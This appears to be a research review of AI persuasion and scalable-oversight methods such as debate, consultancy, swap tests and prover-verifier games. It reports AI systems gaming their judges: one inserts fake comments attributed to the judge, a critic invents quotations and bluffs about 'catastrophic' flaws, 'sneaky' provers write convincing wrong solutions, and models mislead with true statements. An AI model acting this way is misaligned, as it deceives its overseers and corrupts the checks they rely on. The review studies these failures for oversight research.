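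The remaining effect came largely from *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. With standard GPT-4o, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting conspiracy theories still raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking a helper's claims one at a time would therefore catch invented evidence but not a misleading selection of real evidence.

### What makes a conversation persuasive?

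Inventing evidence is one way to persuade, but a developer who selects for persuasion may not get much invented evidence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people of positions on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. They measured persuasion as the difference in agreement, on a 100-point scale, between these people and a control group.

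| Change to the model | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model picks each reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| A later version of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| An instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

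These gains are sizeable, given that the open models in the top two rows started from an average effect of 7.3 points. By comparison, the researchers estimated that training with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points.

The reward model is the closest parallel to effect labels. It was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes of opinion, and at every turn it picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This resembles C2's choice among 16 rubrics, except that the aim was to persuade people of an assigned position. According to a preprint of the study, the reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which made the Llama model at least as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o.

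Selecting for persuasion lowered accuracy in these experiments, but false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims did predict persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and after controlling for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. The most likely explanation is that selection favoured models and replies with more claims, and that models made more mistakes when producing many claims.

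### Does more information mean better information?

The system that combined the most persuasive settings made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average condition had 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. So people heard about 16 accurate claims instead of 5, and about 7 inaccurate ones instead of 1. This would have left them much better informed if they could tell which claims were accurate, but with several times as many errors if they believed everything.

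People seem to be poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

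That study mainly set out to compare AI systems with skilled human persuaders on political issues. The AI systems beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite competitive debaters by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to have come from supplying more information, faster. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI systems down and limited their messages to human length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI systems' lead over debaters with extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The experiment changed speed and length together, so it's unclear which mattered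 more.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen group averages can't establish a cause, but if accuracy were what convinced people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers such set-ups contrived and doubts that AI systems are as persuasive outside the lab. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Neither point is very reassuring for training on a judge's verdicts, because a judge in training is more like a lab participant than a voter. It reads everything the helper writes and gives its verdict immediately.

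### The case for a truth advantage

Many psychologists would still expect truth to have an advantage. Costello and colleagues set out this view before testing it, citing the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier for the claim that people are less gullible than most of us assume, and a meta-analysis by Carpenter for the claim that strong arguments move people more than weak ones. If true claims have more and better evidence behind them, and AI makes arguments almost effortless to produce, the remaining difference between the case for a true claim and the case for a false one should be the quality of the evidence.

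The experiment with the accuracy instruction supports part of this. When GPT-4o had to rely on accurate claims, its case for a conspiracy theory was much weaker than its case against one, presumably because there were fewer accurate claims to make for it. But an invented document makes an argument look stronger, just as a real one does, so people can respond to an argument's quality without responding to its truth. Quality tracks truth only if the persuader can't or won't invent good evidence, or if the judge can check the evidence.

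A persuader who is bad at arguing for false claims can, like an honest one, leave people more likely to believe what is true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models argue for randomly assigned answers to questions about science, logic and probability. Human persuaders convinced their partners 65% of the time when the assigned answer was true and 33% when it was false. Their success rate fell to 26% when they defended a false answer they had earlier rejected. GPT-5's rates were 78% for true answers and 63% for false ones. The difference between the human and AI gaps was not statistically significant, but a smaller gap for AI is what one would expect if the advantage of arguing for the truth depends partly on how badly people argue for things they don't believe. In that case, training a helper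 to persuade would tend to remove the advantage.

### From beliefs to right and wrong answers

Studies of political and conspiracy beliefs can show what makes a text persuasive and whether readers notice false claims, but they are less informative about how people judge answers. Most political positions have no correct label, so the accuracy figures from both Hackenburg studies describe the claims made for a position, not the position itself. In the conspiracy experiments, an automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. Arguing for the truth therefore nearly always meant arguing against something the participant partly believed, so the experiments can't separate the effect of truth from the effect of disagreement. Participants also couldn't settle the question with a short calculation, as a judge can with 2 × 7.

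The experiments by Jones and colleagues avoid most of these problems because their questions have known answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, then discussed some of them with an advisor. In the last conversation, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer. This table compares an experiment in which participants were unsure of that answer with one in which they were confident. The last column applies the formula a/(a + b).

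| Advisor and participant | True answers adopted | False answers adopted | Successful arguments that support a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, participant unsure | 76% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-5, participant confident | 78% | 63% | 55% |
| Human, participant confident | 65% | 33% | 66% |

There was no sign of a truth advantage among unsure participants, whose accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it. GPT-5's advantage with confident participants narrowly missed statistical significance. With an AI advisor, selecting whatever persuaded these people would have raised the share of true answers from 50% to about 55% at best. The advantage was missing when participants were unsure, and people usually ask for help with questions they are unsure about.

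Arguments may still reveal something that a bare answer doesn't. In another of the experiments, some participants talked to an assistant and others saw only a one-line hint. Neither group learned whether its answers were right. In the early rounds, participants who talked to an assistant adopted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones, while those who saw hints adopted 25% and 32%. This is the strongest evidence here that discussion can expose a bad case. But each assistant was either always right or always wrong in those rounds, and the gap between true and false answers was not detectable in the first conversation, so participants may have been reacting to the assistant as much as to each argument.

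A good record also made false arguments more convincing. The same experiment ended with the assistant arguing against an answer that the participant had confidently got right. Participants who had seen the assistant proved right in every earlier round gave up their correct answer 67% of the time, while those who had seen it proved wrong every time did so 21% of the time. Without feedback on earlier answers, participants couldn't tell which kind of assistant they had, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

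In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right or the wrong option. People chose Claude's option almost twice as often when it was right. Much of this advantage for the truth reflects what people already knew, since those who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time.

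Compared with that baseline, Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and its deceptive ones lowered it by 15.1. In log-odds, the two shifts are almost equal, at about +0.69 and −0.65. But the baseline had fewer errors than right answers, so truthful arguments had the larger proportional effect. They reduced errors by about 41%, whereas deceptive ones reduced right answers by about 22%. Whether truth had an advantage here depends on the measure used.

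Compliance with the deceptive arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question during the quiz, while compliance with truthful arguments didn't change significantly. So people may learn to discount a persuader that is often wrong, but ten questions made only a modest difference.

In all these experiments, as in a consultancy, the persuader argued unopposed. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments came closest to presenting the other side, but people received them only after the persuader had finished.

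## Does hearing both sides make persuasion informative?

An unopposed persuader only has to find an argument that the judge will accept. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed making this harder by rewarding a second AI system for defeating the argument. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

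Neither system is rewarded for telling the truth, so the link to truth depends on a hypothesis about arguments, that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the arithmetic question from the opening section, a debater who defends 120 has to keep the judge from noticing that 2 × 7 also makes 14. An opponent can point this out in one line, and the judge can check it. The debater who defends 72 has no such weak point. If most lies are this easy to refute, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and training copies of a model to beat each other should lead them toward that strategy without any labels.

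The hypothesis could fail if exposing a false claim takes far more work than making one. The original theory assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which is impractical for large problems. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that can use exponentially many. But these results concern ideal players. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes early experiments with human debaters in which one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve judges' answers to hard reading questions.

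### Reading questions with the text hidden

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports more success with language models as debaters. The study used questions about science-fiction stories, each paired with the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could read the story. Over three rounds, they argued for opposite answers and quoted from the story, and a tool showed the judge which quotations were genuine.

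The comparison was a *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The consultant's assigned answer was right half the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50%. A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between a judge with no help and one with the full text. People's confidence was also informative. Khan and colleagues found that people were at least 75% sure of about two-thirds of their debate verdicts, and 94% of those verdicts were right.

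They then varied how persuasive the helpers were. In the main method, a model wrote up to 32 versions of each argument and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. The selection used no labels of which answers were correct, so it rewarded only persuasiveness. Across 20 debaters of different strength, the more persuasive ones made the judge more accurate. With consultants, greater persuasiveness lowered the judge's accuracy, because the selection improved their arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones.

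Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones. But that should be true of debaters as well, and their advantage when defending the right answer grew as they became more persuasive. So having an opponent must matter too.

### Why does an opponent reverse the effect?

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose an argument adds e + r to the judge's log-odds for the answer it defends, where e is the support from evidence and r is the effect of style, which either side can use equally well. Let e be +1 for the right answer and −1 for the wrong one. A judge who hears only a consultant accepts the assigned answer with log-odds e + r. In a debate, the log-odds for the right answer are the difference between the two sides' contributions, (1 + r) − (−1 + r) = 2, whatever the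 value of r.

| | Little style (r = 0) | A lot of style (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy: right answers accepted | 73% | 95% |
| Consultancy: wrong answers accepted | 27% | 73% |
| Consultancy: accuracy | 73% | 61% |
| Debate: accuracy | 88% | 88% |

Style makes a judge who hears only a consultant more willing to accept any answer. Plain explanations caused the same change in decision criterion in JUPE. In a debate between equally matched sides, the effects of style cancel out, so accuracy can rise only if the gap in evidence between the right and wrong answers widens. This could happen if both sides look harder for quotations and the story contains better ones for the right answer. If the gap grows from 2 to 3, accuracy rises to 95%.

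The debates fit this account fairly well. Stronger debaters used more genuine quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate. When they left only the quotations, judges were more accurate than with both, so the debaters' arguments had, on balance, been helping the wrong side.

However, the effects of style cancel out only if both sides have the same amount of it. Model judges also favoured longer arguments, so the researchers had to set strict word limits.

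### What do trained debaters learn?

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, repeated the hidden-story task, but trained an eight-billion-parameter model using a variant of direct preference optimisation that rewarded it according to the judge's confidence in its side. They also retrained the judge, because the original agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which made consultancy too easy to beat. Consultants are wrong half the time, so a judge that always agrees with them scores only 50%.

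Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Training also made consultants more convincing. The judge went from siding with them 36% of the time to 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

After training, the debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultant quoted 70% less, although this change was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Arnesen and colleagues then used GPT-4o as a second judge, which had played no part in the training. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have partly learned what worked on the training judge in particular.

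Arnesen and colleagues also compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

- With a single consultant, the judge was right 68% of the time.
- Averaging its separate verdicts on a consultant for each side gave 72%.
- Showing it both consultants' speeches together gave 75%.
- A debate, in which each side could answer the other, gave 77%.

So seven of the nine points came without either side replying to the other. One-round debates, which allowed no reply, also led to verdicts as accurate as those from two-round debates. On these questions, the judge mainly benefited from comparing two cases, whereas the original argument for debate relied on refutation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a method that takes little effort to run, but it leaves open whether debate works against a lie that sounds as good as the truth until somebody refutes it.

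### What if nothing is hidden from the judge?

When the judge can't see the story, debaters can help just by quoting it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

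Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task, but debate improved much less consistently on a judge working alone. With hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest. On text questions with nothing hidden, it helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. The weakest judge did worse with a debate than without one, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only a little, and there was no clear trend on these questions.

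Debaters can give the judge new information by quoting a story it cannot see. If nothing is hidden from the judge, they can help only by correcting its mistakes, as the rubric does for the arithmetic question. But a judge that makes mistakes about the question may also make mistakes about the debate.

Assigning the consultant a wrong answer half the time is also unrealistic, since a developer would normally let a model argue for the answer it believes. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues allowed this, the consultant chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges were about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. When a second model had to oppose the chosen answer, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. On the hidden-text tasks, verdicts were more accurate overall without the opposing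 model, because the consultant was right so often.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with human judges. Its 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. Each judge gave a verdict, talked with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters for three rounds, and then gave a second verdict. The models could consult and cite references.

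Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. The small change under consultancy is the net result of two large, opposite effects. The consultancy figures combine the published results for people who initially agreed with the consultant and people who initially disagreed.

| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
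| Consultant arguing for the right verdict | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong verdict | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 63% | 70% |

A consultant helped people three times as much as a debate when it was right, and did even more harm when it was wrong. With a consultant, people's acceptance of right positions rose from 62% to 84%, and their acceptance of wrong ones rose from 39% to 63%. Using the formulas from the opening section, d' rises only from 0.58 to 0.67, but c falls from about 0 to −0.66, so consultants mainly made people more willing to agree.

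The better format therefore depends on how often the consultant is right. If people responded to a more reliable consultant in the same way, consultancy would match debate's 70% accuracy when the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, people would reach 79% accuracy. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the helper is, or when training might make it less reliable.

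Debate's advantage was also larger among people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than among sceptics (4.7 points, which was not statistically significant).

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions that make debate work when the judge can see everything. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and another copy, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution and there was no critic.

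They scored judges by *macro-F1*. The F1 for correct solutions is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of a judge's "correct" verdicts that are right, and recall R is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for incorrect solutions. If 61% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of 0.38.

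The last column of the table shows the share of correct verdicts in debates where, according to a review of the transcripts, the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% |
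| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 53% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Measured by ordinary accuracy, the gains were smaller, at 8 to 11 points. A simpler prompt for the judge also cut the large Qwen pairing's gain from 14 points to 7.

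Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the three pairings that gained and the two that didn't. In the three that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges tended to treat the critic's statement as testimony to summarise and weigh, and they did less checking of their own than in a consultancy. The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage wasn't enough to produce a gain.

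In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure. In the success, the task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposed program treated the task as impossible only if s was less than n. The smallest possible sum is actually 2n − 1, because the whole tree counts as a subtree of size n and each of the other n − 1 nodes has a subtree of size at least 1. Working alone, the judge went through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and supplied a failing case. The judge then derived the minimum itself, tested n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

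In the failure, the proposed program used a formula that was correct for n ≥ 1 but wrong for n = 0. The critic correctly pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the row for n = 0 described a special case that the program didn't contain, then rejected the objection with high confidence. The judge could have checked the objection just by reading the code.

These examples make the two conditions plausible, but the experiment can't separate them, because both failed in the same two pairings. The judges may also have done less checking than the table suggests. In the three pairings that gained, the judge scored within three points of the critic, whose score it would have matched by copying the critic's verdicts. In a June 2026 version of the post, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong.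 Harder questions may explain some of that drop, but they suspect the judge was mostly "rubber stamping". If so, the critic's verdict helped mainly by giving the judge an answer to copy.

The post also adds mathematics problems, where the gpt-oss pairing did score higher with debate (0.75) than with consultancy (0.68). But the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, so debate only avoided the damage that one-sided advocacy did.

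Replies between proposer and critic again made little difference. In the pairings that gained, judges reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw anything after the critic's opening statement. A single critique may therefore be enough to check an answer. But these critics were free to agree, and nobody had trained them to win, so the results don't show how a judge would cope with a critic rewarded for defeating the proposer.

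### Training with an opponent

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, called Alice, solved competition-style mathematics problems, and another, called Bob, criticised the solutions. A weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used reference answers to measure accuracy, but not in debate training.

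They also trained Alice without Bob, and Alice hacked the judge. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice began inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or to Bob. About 90% of solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Training with Bob prevented this collapse. The judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

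| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Reference answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap to training on correct answers ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6)). The gain is only two points, and the estimate relies on a single run with reference answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider the stability more important, and they are probably right. Without reference answers, a developer wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and could easily train past the peak.

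Showing the judge two solutions did not prevent hacking. When the researchers rewarded whichever of two Alice solutions the judge preferred, hacking began sooner than with single solutions. The effect of style on the judge cancels out only if both solutions have the same amount of it, so a solution with slightly more can still win, and training then reinforces that style. Critics that weren't trained alongside Alice didn't improve the results either.

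### The critic also hacks the judge

Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. Early in training, it often confirmed that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. It often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but it also criticised trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems.

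In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won on almost all problems. Accuracy collapsed in these runs, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's companion post to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The main experiments limited Bob's visible critique to between 50 and 150 words but did not limit its private reasoning. Even with this limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws.

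The problem was worse with a weaker judge. When Kenton, Janzer and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning privately and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, Bob, the critic, routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply. Rebuttals had made no difference in the experiments without training, but they helped here, where the critic had learned to bluff.

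Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie, since developers would discard the critiques after training and keep only Alice. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. This is reasonable for training Alice, but it means successful debate training does not necessarily produce a trustworthy critic. A developer who wants to show critiques to a judge, as C2 does with rubrics, can't assume that Bob's would track the truth.

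The same study also tested a reward very close to an effect label. The researchers froze Alice and rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the *true* verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. Bob improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded Bob for classifying the solutions directly, it learned to do so reasonably well. So Bob could learn which solutions were right but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. The researchers did not examine in detail what Bob wrote, so we don't know whether the small improvement came from better reasons or more effective pressure.

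Another result suggests that persuasion may be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on reference answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap was much smaller for a model trained to win the judge's approval. They attribute this to a judge's weaknesses being similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn from a few questions how to exploit the judge on many others.

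### Tasks without checkable answers

Developers need debate most for tasks such as judging a research plan or summarising a long record of an agent's work. None of these experiments shows that debate works for such tasks, because they all used questions with known answers. The researchers used those answers to check whether judges had become more accurate.

In the tree problem, one small calculation settled whether the program was wrong. An objection to a research plan, however, may be true but minor, so the judge has to decide how much weight to give it. This happens even in mathematics. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, so a critic could correctly expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong.

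Longer tasks also leave more room for arguments that are persuasive but too complex for the judge to evaluate, which researchers call *obfuscated arguments*. A debater can be unable to show where such an argument goes wrong, even if its conclusion is false. The 150-word limit that restrained Bob could make the error harder to show, because a subtle flaw in a long plan may take more words to explain.

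For tasks without reference answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger model, held out of training, to measure whether debate is working. This check would show whether the trained model had fooled only its own judge. But it could miss errors that both judges share, and models trained against one judge have already learned to deceive stronger ones. Debate also assumes that both sides are trying to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two copies of an already misaligned model could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

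## How can one test whether help tracks the truth?

Debate needs a second model that tries to win. A developer with only one helper can still compare the two sides with a *swap test*, in which the helper supports the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, and the judge sees one case at a time. If the helper can move the judge as far toward 120 as toward 72 in the arithmetic question from the opening section, the size of the shift doesn't show which answer is right.

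Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, express the result of such a test as an *agent score difference*:

agent score difference = log p(right answer, when the helper argues for it) − log p(wrong answer, when the helper argues for it)

Both terms use the judge's probabilities. In their example, the judge believes a truthful helper with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to 1. The earlier formula for a truth advantage, a/(a + b), implies that 57% of the successful arguments would support a right answer.

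They prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy because accuracy depends on which side the helper chooses. In an imaginary protocol they call OpenTrust, the helper picks any answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school-level mathematics problems, so OpenTrust would give even a weak judge high accuracy on them. But OpenTrust's agent score difference is log 1 − log 1 = 0, because the judge would believe a false answer just as firmly.

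Effect labels have the same weakness. In a hypothetical example, two helpers each support the correct answer out of two 80% of the time, and the judge starts undecided.

| | Persuasive helper | Truth-tracking helper |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability for a right answer, when supported | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Judge's probability for a wrong answer, when supported | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Share of texts labelled "helpful" | 80% | 80% |
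| Average shift toward the label | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Agent score difference | 0 | 0.22 |
| Average shift if the helper is right only 40% of the time | −0.06 | +0.04 |

The two helpers have the same effect labels and the same average shift. A rule that keeps the texts with the largest shifts toward the label, as C2's does, would favour the persuasive helper, because its best texts move the judge to 0.80 instead of 0.75. Only the score difference gives any sign of what happens on harder questions.

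The score difference needs a baseline because it can be positive even when the judge ignores the helper. If the judge assigns the right answer a probability of 0.7 whatever the helper writes, the difference is log 0.7 − log 0.3 = 0.85, all of it from the judge's own knowledge. Only an increase over that baseline should be credited to the help.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 mathematics problems, each with a plausible wrong answer written by a model. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and three stronger models, some with a calculator, were the helpers. The researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores to avoid infinite values. By their formula, this version equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2.

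| What the judge sees | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| A consultant it can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |

A single argument did not strengthen the judge's own tendency to favour the truth, and a consultant removed most of that tendency. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that talking to the helper makes the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the consultants also had different instructions, under which convincing the judge was their only goal. The study used one judge and 100 questions, so debate's small lead over the unaided judge is tentative.

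The swap test also assumes that a helper told to defend a wrong answer does so as well as one trying to deceive. A model that argues weakly or switches sides, as GPT-5.2 did with conspiracy theories, gets a good score for the wrong reason. The helper must also be free to invent evidence, since an instruction to be accurate mainly weakens the case for the wrong answer, as it did with GPT-4o. An average can also hide a few questions on which deception works very well, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst cases too.

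For rubrics, a developer can ask the helper to write the most convincing criteria in favour of each answer. C2 had the helper write all its rubrics under the same instructions and then kept the extremes as its helpful and misleading pairs, so these pairs don't come from such a test, though they resemble its results.

### Training against a deceptive helper

A developer can build the swap into training. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a judge called the *verifier* learns to answer a yes/no question correctly, while a more powerful helper, the *prover*, learns to get a "yes" from it whether or not that is correct. A good verifier is *complete*, meaning that some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

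The order of play is essential. The verifier has to choose its checking rule before it sees the question and before the prover chooses what to send. If the prover had to commit first, its best strategy would be to send uninformative messages, because the verifier would use anything informative to catch it. If the verifier saw the question before choosing its rule, it could choose "always yes" or "always no", whichever fit the question, and would never learn to check anything.

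In one test, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a certain colour, but it could inspect only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true case and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. Another verifier, trained with a prover that always wanted the correct answer, also accepted every true case but rejected none of the false ones. (The table calls this figure precision, but a precision of zero is impossible alongside perfect recall. The caption's word, specificity, fits.)

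Rubric-ARM also trains its helper and judge on a shared reward, so their joint success is no evidence that the judge could resist a helper trained to mislead it. One could test this by freezing the judge and training a new helper to mislead it.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) extended the game to written solutions of school-level mathematics problems. A large model from the GPT-4 family played two roles. As the "helpful" prover, it was rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover, for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the large model's compute. It learned from labelled solutions of both kinds, so a trick that worked in one round tended to fail in the next.

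The sneaky prover took longer in later rounds to find convincing wrong solutions, and its errors became subtler. One early solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. A later one does its arithmetic correctly but sets a girl's age at five times her friend's when the problem says three times.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) provides the most relevant result, which comes from human judges who had played no part in the training. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 verdicts. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so agreeing more readily could not have raised their accuracy. When the model had been trained only to be correct, people made nearly twice as many errors as they did with less optimised solutions. After prover-verifier training, they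 judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and the model kept half of the gain in correctness.

Evidence about how well people resist the sneaky prover is weaker. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. In the same pilot, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, regardless of correctness, did not significantly change people's accuracy.

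A judge can also learn to recognise the deceptive helper by its style instead of checking its work. Early in training, a tiny model could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones by surface features. Under one version of the reward, it could do so throughout training, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. C2's judge, which learns to reject misleading rubrics, could also come to rely on style if those rubrics are written differently from helpful ones.

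The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute led to degenerate solutions, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues did not tune the settings separately for each size, so these limits may not be fundamental.

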